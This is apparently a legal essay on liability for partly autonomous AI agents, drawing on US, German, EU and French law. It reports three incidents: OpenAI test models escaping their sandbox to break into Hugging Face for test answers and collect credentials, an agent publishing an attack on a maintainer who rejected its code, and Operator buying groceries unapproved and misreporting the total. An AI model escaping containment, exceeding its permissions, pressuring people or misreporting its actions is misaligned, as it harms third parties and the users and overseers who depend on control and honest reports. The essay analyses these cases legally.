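# How the law can classify partly autonomous AI: tools, fire, animals, dangerous activities, ships, electronic agents and employees

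## Things, persons and AI agents

Lawyers in most countries divide the world into persons and things. A person can own property, make contracts, commit wrongs and be sued for them. Together these capacities are called legal personhood. Human beings, companies, cities and universities all have it. A thing has none of these capacities, so nobody can sue a lorry or a dog, however much damage it does. There are a few exceptions, such as ships, which can be sued.

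An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, in software or in the physical world, without a person approving each step. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act on behalf of somebody else, the principal, and under the principal's control. An AI agent is not a legal agent just because both are called agents. Under current law an AI agent is a thing, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against treating it as anything else. But an AI agent chooses its own steps, and most rules about things assume that a person chooses them.

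Judges and legislators have long made exceptions to that assumption, with special rules for fire that spreads, animals that stray, ships that collide, slaves who traded for their masters and, more recently, programs that place orders without human review. Each set of rules could be extended to AI agents, but how well it fits depends on the kind of case. Three recent cases make useful tests because they differ in who ran the agent, who was harmed and how badly.

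### Three incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. To see their full abilities, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in an environment it had tried to wall off from the internet. The models got out, and on 11 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for answers to the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's fullest account for general readers, describes the episode as evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

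In that account, most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading software would have accepted, and the break-in did not improve the score. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read a public description of the test and wrongly concluded that the answer alone would not earn the marks.

Hugging Face was the main victim. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI later reported more damage. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. OpenAI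 (2026) found that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services. The agents harmed OpenAI itself too, by reading 956 secrets stored on its systems. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judged the immediate consequences limited, but noted that the same behaviour could have been much worse inside a hospital or a power grid.

When Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had told law enforcement, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose model was behind it. An alert on OpenAI's own network on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, they connected the agents to the attack.

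The second incident is much smaller and in some ways nastier. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected code submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then wrote and published an article attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), Shambaugh called the article an attempt to "damage my reputation and shame me into accepting its changes". At first he did not know who owned the agent.

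In the middle of the month, somebody came forward anonymously and described the agent as a "social experiment" to find out whether it could contribute to open-source software without human help. According to The Decoder, the person also said they had neither ordered the article nor read it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh. This account may be true, but the person has an obvious interest in giving it, and their anonymity makes it hard for outsiders to check.

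The third incident involved Operator, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser on the user's behalf. In a February 2025 column, reprinted by the NZ Herald, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to his grocery accounts so that it could search them, without considering that this also gave it access to his saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, moved on to the delivery service Instacart, and stopped posting updates. Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later he learned from his phone that Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. With a tip and priority, delivery, service and bag fees, the total was $31.43, which Operator misreported as $19.68.

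OpenAI had written in *Introducing Operator* that the product should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. When Fowler complained, OpenAI conceded that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records a purchase that the user had not authorised.

### Whose act, and who pays

The distinction between persons and things dates back at least to the Roman jurist Gaius, who wrote in the second century that all law concerns persons, things or actions. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, gives the modern version in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, where he says that victims can get redress only for harms committed by a person or a corporation that answers to a court.

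A legal person needs neither a body nor a mind, as the corporation shows, but a corporation depends on human beings to act. A company signs a lease when a director signs it, and trespasses when an employee climbs a fence on its orders. Almost every corporate act can be traced to a human being whose act counts as the company's. In the Hugging Face breach, humans designed and started the test, but none of them broke into anything. Fortune (2026) called it unclear whether OpenAI's agents are entities in their own right or an extension of the company. The idea that they are separate entities is hard to reconcile with current law, since no statute or court has given software the capacity to be a defendant, but whether they are an extension of the company is a real problem.

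Lawyers distinguish attribution from liability. Attribution is the rule that decides whose act an event counts as. Liability is the duty to pay for the consequences or put them right. The two usually occur together, which is why people confuse them, but one can exist without the other. Whether Fowler bought the eggs is a question of attribution. If the order counts as his, he has a contract with the shop and owes it the money. Whether OpenAI should reimburse him is a question of liability, and OpenAI could owe him the full amount without having been the buyer.

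Attribution can depend on the division between persons and things in ways that nobody planned. American federal law caps what a cardholder owes for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. The statute defines unauthorised use as use by "a person other than the cardholder" who lacks authority and from whose use the cardholder gets no benefit. Operator is not a person, so on a literal reading the cap does not cover its purchases unless a court treats OpenAI as the one who used the card. The cap would not have helped Fowler anyway, because the sum was below $50 and he presumably received the eggs, but the wording would have mattered a good deal if Operator had made a much larger purchase.

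Something similar happens with knowledge. In September 2026 the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach, in part under California's anti-hacking law. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges both that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness.

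LASST has good reason to plead both, because the choice of category could decide the case on its own. The agents' logged reasoning describes the attack as "arguably unauthorized", which would be close to a confession if a human burglar had written it. But if an AI agent is an instrument, meaning a thing through which a person acts, a court cannot treat it as knowing anything, and LASST needs to show what some human at OpenAI knew. If the agent is more like an employee, its knowledge might count as the company's.

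A California statute known as AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST relies on it in its suit against OpenAI. It also relies on a blunter claim, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, quotes from the complaint: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The statute does not establish that responsibility. The plaintiff still needs a ground of liability, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or point to someone else's fault. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

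### Three grounds of liability

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and by breaking it caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. A well-known example is the barge *Anna C*, which broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, drifted against a tanker and sank. The bargee had been ashore for most of a day, so there was nobody aboard to raise the alarm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) Judge Learned Hand held the barge's owner partly to blame, and put the test as an inequality. A careful person takes a precaution when

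B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Courts almost never have numbers to put in. The formula is still a fair summary of what the two sides argue about.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed the state's own suit over the Hugging Face breach in November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The claim has some support. In late May an OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test could go on. OpenAI admits that, with the benefit of hindsight, early signals could have led to a quicker response. Hindsight is a proper objection in negligence, where the test is what a careful company would have done with what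 it knew at the time, but it is a weaker objection when staff had read an alert two weeks before the breach. OpenAI's better argument is that the people who handled the security problem in early July did not know what the other team had seen in May, although a victim might reply that a careful company would have made sure they did.

Bonta has framed the case as public nuisance rather than negligence. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he claims that OpenAI's practices endanger the public. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That reply also counts against OpenAI, because a problem that the whole industry knows about is foreseeable.

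Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove a lack of care. If a wheel falls off an aircraft and goes through the roof of a gardener's greenhouse in Kent, the aircraft's owner has to pay under the Civil Aviation Act 1982, however well the mechanics did their work. Liability is still not automatic, because the gardener must prove that the wheel came from that aircraft and what the damage cost. The gardener will also recover less if partly at fault for the damage.

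Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. If a bakery's driver runs over a pedestrian while making deliveries, the bakery must pay damages even if it chose and trained the driver carefully. But the pedestrian must first show that the driver did something wrong, usually by being careless. This requirement is hard to apply to AI agents because carelessness is a failing of persons, and it is far from obvious how a court should treat a claim that software was careless.

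### Limited autonomy

All three incidents involve what might be called limited autonomy. The AI agent chooses the steps towards a goal that others have set, within permissions that others have granted. An agent that set its own goals and was accountable to nobody would be a different and harder subject.

Statutes give little guidance on what counts as limited autonomy. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy". Its preamble explains that this means some degree of independence from human involvement, but the Act does not list the levels. The United Nations body that drafts model laws for international trade avoided calling systems "autonomous".

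In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang sort agents by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | The user's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and makes the decisions; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and expertise when the agent, which leads, asks for them |
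| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent to something risky |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can switch the agent off |

(The "operator" at level 1 is a human role, not OpenAI's product of the same name.) Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable model can be at level 1 if its designers make it wait for instructions.

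OpenAI designed Operator for somewhere between levels 2 and 4. The user could take over the browser, as a collaborator does, and was meant to approve any order. When Operator bought the eggs, it behaved as a level 5 agent, and a poor one, because the user was not observing it. MJ Rathbun was at level 5 from the start, if its owner's account is right, because the point of the experiment was for it to work without human help. The models that attacked Hugging Face also belong at level 5, though they were observed even less than that level implies. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not by default monitor the system on which it ran such evaluations.

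Two of the agents were at the top of the scale by design, and the third got there by malfunction. This matters if legal consequences depend on the levels. If the designed level counts, the developer chooses its own legal category, and Fowler's Operator counts as a supervised product even when it was acting unsupervised. If actual behaviour counts, nobody can know the category until after the harm, when it is too late to buy insurance. The designed level seems to me the more workable test for regulators and insurers, but it would need another rule for agents that exceed it.

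The other half of the definition, permission, is also ambiguous. It can mean what the system lets the agent do or what a person has agreed to. Fowler's login let Operator spend his money, but Fowler had agreed only to a search. MJ Rathbun evidently had the means to publish an article, but its owner says that nobody asked it for this one. In the Hugging Face case, the agents went beyond permission in both senses by getting past technical barriers that OpenAI had put up on purpose. The goal did not stay fixed either. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their assigned task and were collecting access and credentials for the group to use.

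### Four questions for every category

Anyone who proposes to treat AI agents like dogs, ships or employees should be able to say what the proposal would do for Hugging Face, Shambaugh and Fowler. Most of the answer depends on who is liable, what the victim must prove, which harms are covered, and what funds are available for compensation.

Responsibility is easiest to assign when one company fills every role. The developer of an AI agent builds or trains it, and the deployer puts it to use. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was both. Fowler's case is less clear, because OpenAI built Operator and ran it on its own service, while Fowler chose the task, typed in the passwords and left the room. In the MJ Rathbun case, the candidates include the developer of the underlying model and the agent's anonymous owner. Weinstock, who classifies AI agents by kinds of canine, counts this agent as a fox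 because it had no owner whom anyone could hold to account. It did have an owner, but Shambaugh had no name to put on the court papers, and a rule that makes owners liable does little for a victim who cannot find the owner.

Before proving a claim, a claimant must find out what happened. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events but could not tell whose model it was. It learned that from OpenAI, which, as Booth points out, had no legal duty to disclose it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report safety incidents only where there is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The defendant also holds much of the evidence about precautions, so an outsider would find it hard to succeed under a category that requires proof of carelessness.

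In the United States, a private person who sues for defamation must generally show that the defendant was at least careless about whether the statement was true. MJ Rathbun's owner says that no human read the article before it was published, so Shambaugh would have to persuade a court that letting an agent publish unread work was itself careless. I expect many judges would accept that argument.

None of the three incidents involved physical injury or property damage, the harms that liability rules handle best. Hugging Face lost confidential data and staff time. Courts in England and most American states are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and some strict liability rules cover only injury and property damage. Shambaugh suffered harm to his reputation, which is covered by a separate body of law. Fowler lost $31.43. Almost any legal system would recognise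 that loss, but almost nobody would sue over it, so a rule that works only through lawsuits would not help him, or even a million people with the same complaint.

An AI agent owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless unless somebody had first set aside a fund or bought insurance. OpenAI could pay for what happened to Hugging Face; Fortune reported that it was preparing in August 2026 to sell shares to the public. Nobody can say what MJ Rathbun's owner could pay. The two lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach mostly seek remedies other than money. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. LASST wants an order that bars OpenAI, and the agents it builds, from entering other people's computers without authorisation. It does not ask for damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to its suit.

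## Tools and products

When no statute specifically covers an AI system, a court will usually treat the system as a tool. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes this as the current law for both AI agents and ordinary software. Deborah DeMott, an American authority on agency law, also regards AI agents as instruments.

When a tool causes harm, its user or its maker may be liable. A crane operator who swings a load into a parked van is responsible for the accident, but if the cable snaps because the factory spliced it badly, the manufacturer has to pay. If an AI agent counts as a tool, the victim can therefore sue the user, the maker or both, under different rules. The best-known case so far concerns a company that used a chatbot to deal with its own customers.

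### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could travel first and claim the lower fare afterwards by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims made after the journey.

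Moffatt believed the chatbot, bought a ticket out for $794.98 and a ticket back for $845.38 (Canadian dollars), and applied for the refund on 17 November. After months of emails, an employee admitted in February that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Air Canada still refused the refund but offered a $200 coupon. Moffatt, without a lawyer, took the claim to the tribunal that decides small claims in British Columbia.

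In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" phrase is now widely attributed to Air Canada, including by the security expert Bruce Schneier (Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*), but it is Rivers's reading of an argument that the airline barely made. The argument it did make is stranger, because employers are normally liable for what their servants do, so Air Canada would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been a servant.

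Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. That made the chatbot's statement Air Canada's, but Moffatt still had to show negligence. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, although he had no evidence about how it worked, because Air Canada had supplied none. He inferred the carelessness from the wrong answer and from the airline's failure to explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A defendant that produced records of its testing might have made negligence much harder to prove.

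The award was $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. Rivers made two $10 arithmetic errors, both in Air Canada's favour. On his own component figures, the damages should have been $670.88.

*Moffatt* does not bind any court, and the chatbot in that case only gave information, rather than buying, deleting or breaking into anything. The defendant was also easy to identify, since Air Canada ran the chatbot on its own site for its own business. Responsibility for Fowler's eggs is harder to assign, because OpenAI ran Operator but Fowler used it for his own shopping, so it was a tool of both. Schneier raises the same difficulty about a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build shopping agents, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for purchases the customer does not want.

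### Google's summaries

A court in Munich faced the question of authorship more directly in 2026, in a case about the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. The claimants were two related publishing companies. When somebody typed the name of their online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary that followed began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do. Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies. One of the sources it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

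German law distinguishes between someone who directly interferes with another person's rights and someone who merely contributes to the interference. Search engines normally count as contributors and need to act only once somebody has told them of an obvious violation. The regional court LG München I (2026) held on 28 May 2026 that Google had interfered directly, because the summaries were its own statements. Google had introduced the system, and nobody else could influence its algorithms. The summaries also contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, and the court pointed out that the publishers would have had nobody to sue over those claims if Google were not responsible.

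Earlier German rulings had spared search engines a general duty to check the pages they link to, on the ground that nobody could use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges did not extend this reasoning to AI summaries, because people can find their way with the links alone. They also rejected the argument that users know they should check what an AI tells them. A newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it, and a summary that everybody had to check would be of little use.

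The court's reasoning on free speech is less consistent. German law protects opinions broadly, and some of the attacks on the publishers counted as opinions. But the court gave Google less protection than a human critic would get, because an algorithm produced the text and it did not express anyone's conviction. This is defensible, since Google was running a service rather than joining a debate, but it fits awkwardly with treating Google as the author when deciding liability.

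The ruling is also narrower than some commentary suggests. It is an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and it awards no damages. This kind of injunction does not require fault, whereas damages under the general tort provision of the German Civil Code require intent or negligence. The judges did not decide whether Google has to check a summary only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google still had not checked. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google plans to appeal.

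Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, groups the judgment with rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and sees German courts converging on holding companies liable for what their AI writes. But on 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's claim over AI summaries that recommended cheap imitations of its scents. The judges reasoned that the operator of the search engine did not steer the content of the summaries and only provided the technical conditions for presenting what others had written.

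The conflict arises partly because the Berlin case was about trademarks. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the sign in its own commercial communication, and whether it did so is a narrower question than whose words they are. But it is hard to see how nobody steers the text. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) favours the Berlin approach, partly because liability for every generated sentence could push companies into suppressing too much. That is a reasonable worry about the remedy, but it does not show that the sentences belong to someone other than the company.

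The Munich approach would help Shambaugh. If the owner of MJ Rathbun put the agent to work and nobody else controlled it, the article would count as the owner's statement, and to get an injunction Shambaugh would not have to prove that publishing it unread was careless. Shambaugh would still need to find out who the owner was.

### Statutes against blaming the machine

Several American legislatures have acted to stop defendants from blaming an AI system for harm. The most direct measure is California's AB 316, which LASST invokes against OpenAI. Under it, a defendant "may not assert" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, so the rule applies whether the defendant ran a simple chatbot or a group of hacking agents.

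Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide as the reason for California's AB 316. Before the bill passed, the state Senate amended it to clarify which defences remain available, including foreseeability (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025).

Under AB 316, OpenAI may not argue to a Californian jury that it escapes liability because its agents decided for themselves to attack Hugging Face. It may still make the similar-sounding argument that no reasonable company would have expected them to. The statute rules out the inference that nobody is liable because nobody told the AI to do what it did, and leaves the rest of the law of negligence unchanged.

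Idaho's 2022 statute, reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood" in the state. The same rule applies to animals, objects and features of the natural environment. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), Tammy Nichols, the representative who proposed the statute, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

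North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list of exclusions. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that the list also covers land, atmospheric gases, weather and plants.

These personhood statutes help victims less than AB 316 does. They stop a defendant from arguing that the AI should be sued instead, which no American court was likely to accept anyway, but they do not make any human or company liable in its place. They would also prevent a state from trying something like the "electronic persons" that the European Parliament suggested in 2017.

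### When the tool is defective

A victim who cannot hold the user liable can claim against the manufacturer. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, often without proof that they were careless. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage of a kind the law covers, and a causal link between the two.

American lawyers usually divide product defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle. A design defect affects every unit, and in most states the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The third kind is a failure to give an adequate warning. Whether software is a product is unsettled in the United States. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to go ahead in a case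 about a teenager's suicide, but it is too early to call that a general rule.

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An AI developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control. Free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

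Suppose a family in Lyon asks an AI agent to sort the receipts on their home computer, and it deletes a folder of photographs. Their claim would proceed as follows.

1. **Damage.** The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It leaves out property that people use only for their work, and data that they use for work at all, even if they also use it privately. The photographs qualify.
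2. **Defect.** A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented it, its foreseeable uses, and the effect of any ability to go on learning after its release.
3. **Causation.** The family must show that the defect caused the loss, and not, for example, that a failing hard disk did.

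Victims often find these steps hard to prove against a software company, so the directive creates several presumptions, all of which the company can rebut. If the family has a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can also have it presumed.

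A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Under the directive, that defence fails if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within the manufacturer's control. This rule suits AI agents because their developers often keep changing them after release. In most countries, the manufacturer can still argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. But it is well known that AI agents make mistakes, so this defence would have to concern an unusually surprising mistake.

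All this improves the position of the family in Lyon. It would do nothing for the victims of the 2025 and 2026 incidents, even if all three incidents had happened in Lyon after the directive took effect. Only human beings can claim under the directive, which excludes Hugging Face. It does not cover harm to reputation, so Shambaugh would have to prove a medically recognised psychological injury. It also does not cover purely financial loss, which is all Fowler suffered.

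The European Commission had planned a companion law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022 for fault-based claims under national law. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies, and people whose losses are purely financial or reputational, will therefore have to rely on national rules, without the help with proof that European law gives the Lyon family.

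### One error in 10,000

A product is defective only if something is wrong with it, and it is not obvious what that means for an AI agent that is right almost every time.

Take an imaginary agent that tidies files on home computers. It carries out a million tasks a day and, once in 10,000 tasks, deletes something it should have kept. That makes 100 victims a day and 36,500 a year. (The error rate is modest by current standards. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of Google's AI summaries, which he works out as 16,000 erroneous summaries a second. His sum assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true figure is probably lower, but still enormous.)

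If one in every 10,000 bottles from a plant were cracked, anyone cut by one would have a strong claim, because the manufacturer did not intend to sell it that way. The deleted photographs are a different case because every customer has the same software. The error comes from the combination of the task, the files and the way the model generates each answer, often with some randomness. The Berlin judges noted that Google's summaries cannot be reliably repeated for this reason, and a family that asked its agent to sort the same receipts again might well see it make no mistakes.

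A single error does not show a manufacturing defect. It does not show a design defect either, because the claimant has to compare designs, and the comparison depends on error rates. One error in 10,000 would be very good for a spelling checker and unacceptable for a car's brakes. For a program that can delete family photographs, a court would want to know how often competing agents make such errors, and whether the developer could have added a step that asked the user before deleting anything. The second question may give the claimant the easiest way to win, because a confirmation step costs little to add and people can understand it without a statistician.

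The directive's presumption for obvious malfunctions gives more weight to a single error if the error looks strange. Anybody would see a malfunction if an AI deleted wedding photographs when asked to sort receipts. Putting a receipt in the wrong tax year looks like an ordinary mistake, though it could cost the family more. How strange an error looks is not a good guide to how often it happens or how much damage it does.

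Claimants who prove that the agent was defective because a reasonable design would have erred less often must still prove that the defect caused their losses. If the better design would have erred once in 30,000 tasks, about 33 of the 100 daily errors would have happened anyway. Nobody can tell which ones, but each victim can show a 67% likelihood that the defect was to blame. All 100 would win, including the 33 or so who would have been harmed anyway. If the better design would have erred once in 15,000 tasks, about 67 errors would have happened anyway, and the likelihood that the defect was to blame falls to a third for each victim. If the developer can prove these rates, all 100 would lose, including the 33 or so whom the defect did harm.

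Herbosch compares the causation problem to medical malpractice, where a court often cannot know whether a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. The comparison is good, but courts have dealt with the medical cases differently. Many American states let a patient receive compensation for a proportion of the loss when they lost a chance of recovery. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005) the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, refused to allow this. The American approach would give each victim in the second case of the agent example a third of what they had lost, and the developer would pay roughly for the harm it had caused.

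### Whether ordinary rules are enough

Herbosch, who teaches law at KU Leuven in Belgium, uses the comparison to argue that existing tort law can handle AI agents if courts and legislators make targeted changes. In his view, good liability rules minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Requiring perfection from developers would waste money, because each gain in accuracy costs more than the one before. The law already deals with products that cannot be perfect, and he suggests classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that claimants would have a specific flaw to look for, like a crack in a bottle. He thinks proposals to make AI agents persons, or to hold companies vicariously liable for them, are misplaced.

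Herbosch also thinks that many scholars exaggerate how unpredictable AI is. A developer may not foresee a particular output, but can usually foresee the type, and that is normally enough for negligence. The Hugging Face breach supports this. OpenAI's staff had warnings weeks before the break-in, so a court could find carelessness without any new legal theory, even though the breach looks like the unforeseeable act of an independent machine. The article also describes existing systems as capable only of specific, targeted tasks, which is no longer a good description of agents that kept up an attack for days and began collecting credentials for purposes of their own choosing.

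The strongest reply to Herbosch concerns the errors that remain when everybody has been careful, and it does not depend on AI being mysterious. If the average loss from the file-tidying agent's errors is €50, the victims lose €1,825,000 a year in total. Halving the error rate would save them €912,500 a year. If that would cost the developer €3 million a year, a careful company would not make the improvement under Learned Hand's formula, so the developer is not negligent and owes nothing. If the developer doubles the number of tasks, the victims' losses double too, and it still owes nothing.

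Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in 1980 that negligence liability encourages people to take care but gives them no reason to do less of a risky activity when they are already careful. Strict liability encourages them to do both, because a company that pays for every accident has to consider whether each extra task is worth the risk.

The objection to strict liability that follows most naturally from Herbosch's framework concerns what he calls benefit externalisation. If much of an AI agent's benefit goes to people who never pay the developer, a developer that had to pay for all of the harm would run too few tasks. That could be true of a medical agent, but it is less persuasive for an agent that tidies files for paying customers, because the developer can charge them a little more.

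How much this matters depends on the size of the losses. The file-tidying agent's expected harm is half a cent per task, and making the developer pay for it would prevent hardly any useful tasks. An agent with the same error rate and an average loss of €50,000 would cause €5 of expected harm per task, and a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have to pay for any of it.

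## Things in a person's keeping in French law

French law has a rule that might make even a careful developer, or whoever put an AI agent to work, pay for the harm the agent does. Under the first paragraph of article 1242 of the *Code civil* (article 1384 until 2016), people are liable for the damage they do and for the damage done by things in their keeping (*garde*). The person who has a thing in their keeping is its *gardien*, or keeper.

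Judges made almost all of this rule. For most of the nineteenth century, lawyers read the words about things only as an introduction to the articles that follow, on animals and collapsing buildings. In 1896 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for private law, relied on those words to hold the owner of a steam tug liable after its boiler exploded and killed a mechanic named Teffaine. A bad weld had caused the explosion, but the court held that the owner could not avoid liability by blaming the builder or showing that the defect was hidden.

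### Keeping as a matter of fact

In 1925 a lorry belonging to a shop in Belfort knocked down and injured a girl named Lise Jand'heur. The appeal judges reasoned that because somebody had been driving the lorry, the harm was the driver's doing and the family had to prove a fault. On 13 February 1930 the combined chambers of the Cour de cassation disagreed. They made no distinction between things that a person is moving and things that nobody is moving, and held that keepers cannot escape liability by proving that they were not at fault or that the cause of the accident is unknown. The second defence would help the developer of an opaque AI model.

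A keeper still has some defences. An outside event frees the keeper from all liability if it was unforeseeable and irresistible, and a fault by the victim reduces the damages, according to Leduc (2025) in *L'I.A et la responsabilité civile*, the French national report for a law conference in South Korea.

*Jand'heur* left open who the keeper is. On Christmas night in 1929, a thief in Nancy stole a car that a doctor named Franck had lent to his son, ran over a postman and disappeared. The postman's family sued Franck, and the case went to the Cour de cassation twice. In 1941 the court held that Franck had stopped being the car's keeper when he lost its "use, direction and control" (quoted in a case note on mafr.fr). Those three powers have defined keeping ever since. According to a course at the Université d'Orléans, owners are presumed to be the keepers of what they own, but they can prove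 that the keeping had passed to someone else.

The definition is fair to Franck but hard on the postman's family, who could claim only against a thief nobody had found. Shambaugh would have had the same problem, because the owner of MJ Rathbun was unnamed.

A person can be the keeper of a thing without understanding much. In 1984 the Cour de cassation held that a three-year-old boy was the keeper of the stick he was holding when he fell off a swing and blinded another child in one eye. A company that does not understand how its AI agent works is at least as able to direct and control the agent as the boy was to direct and control the stick.

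### The oxygen cylinder

A car thief takes control of everything about the car that matters, but a carrier who delivers a sealed gas cylinder controls only how it is handled, not what is inside. In a 1946 thesis, the French legal scholar Berthold Goldman proposed dividing the keeping of a thing in such cases. Whoever handles the thing is the keeper of its behaviour, and is liable for accidents caused by how they use it. Whoever could inspect and control what is inside, usually the manufacturer, is the keeper of its structure, and is liable for accidents caused by its internal make-up.

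The courts took up the idea ten years later. A cylinder of compressed oxygen from L'Oxygène liquide had exploded during delivery and injured people. The appeal judges cleared the manufacturer, holding that the keeping had passed to others. On 5 January 1956 the Cour de cassation quashed their decision because they had not asked whether the people holding the cylinder could supervise and control all its elements, as well as use it. After a rehearing, the court confirmed in 1960 that the manufacturer was still the keeper of the cylinder's structure.

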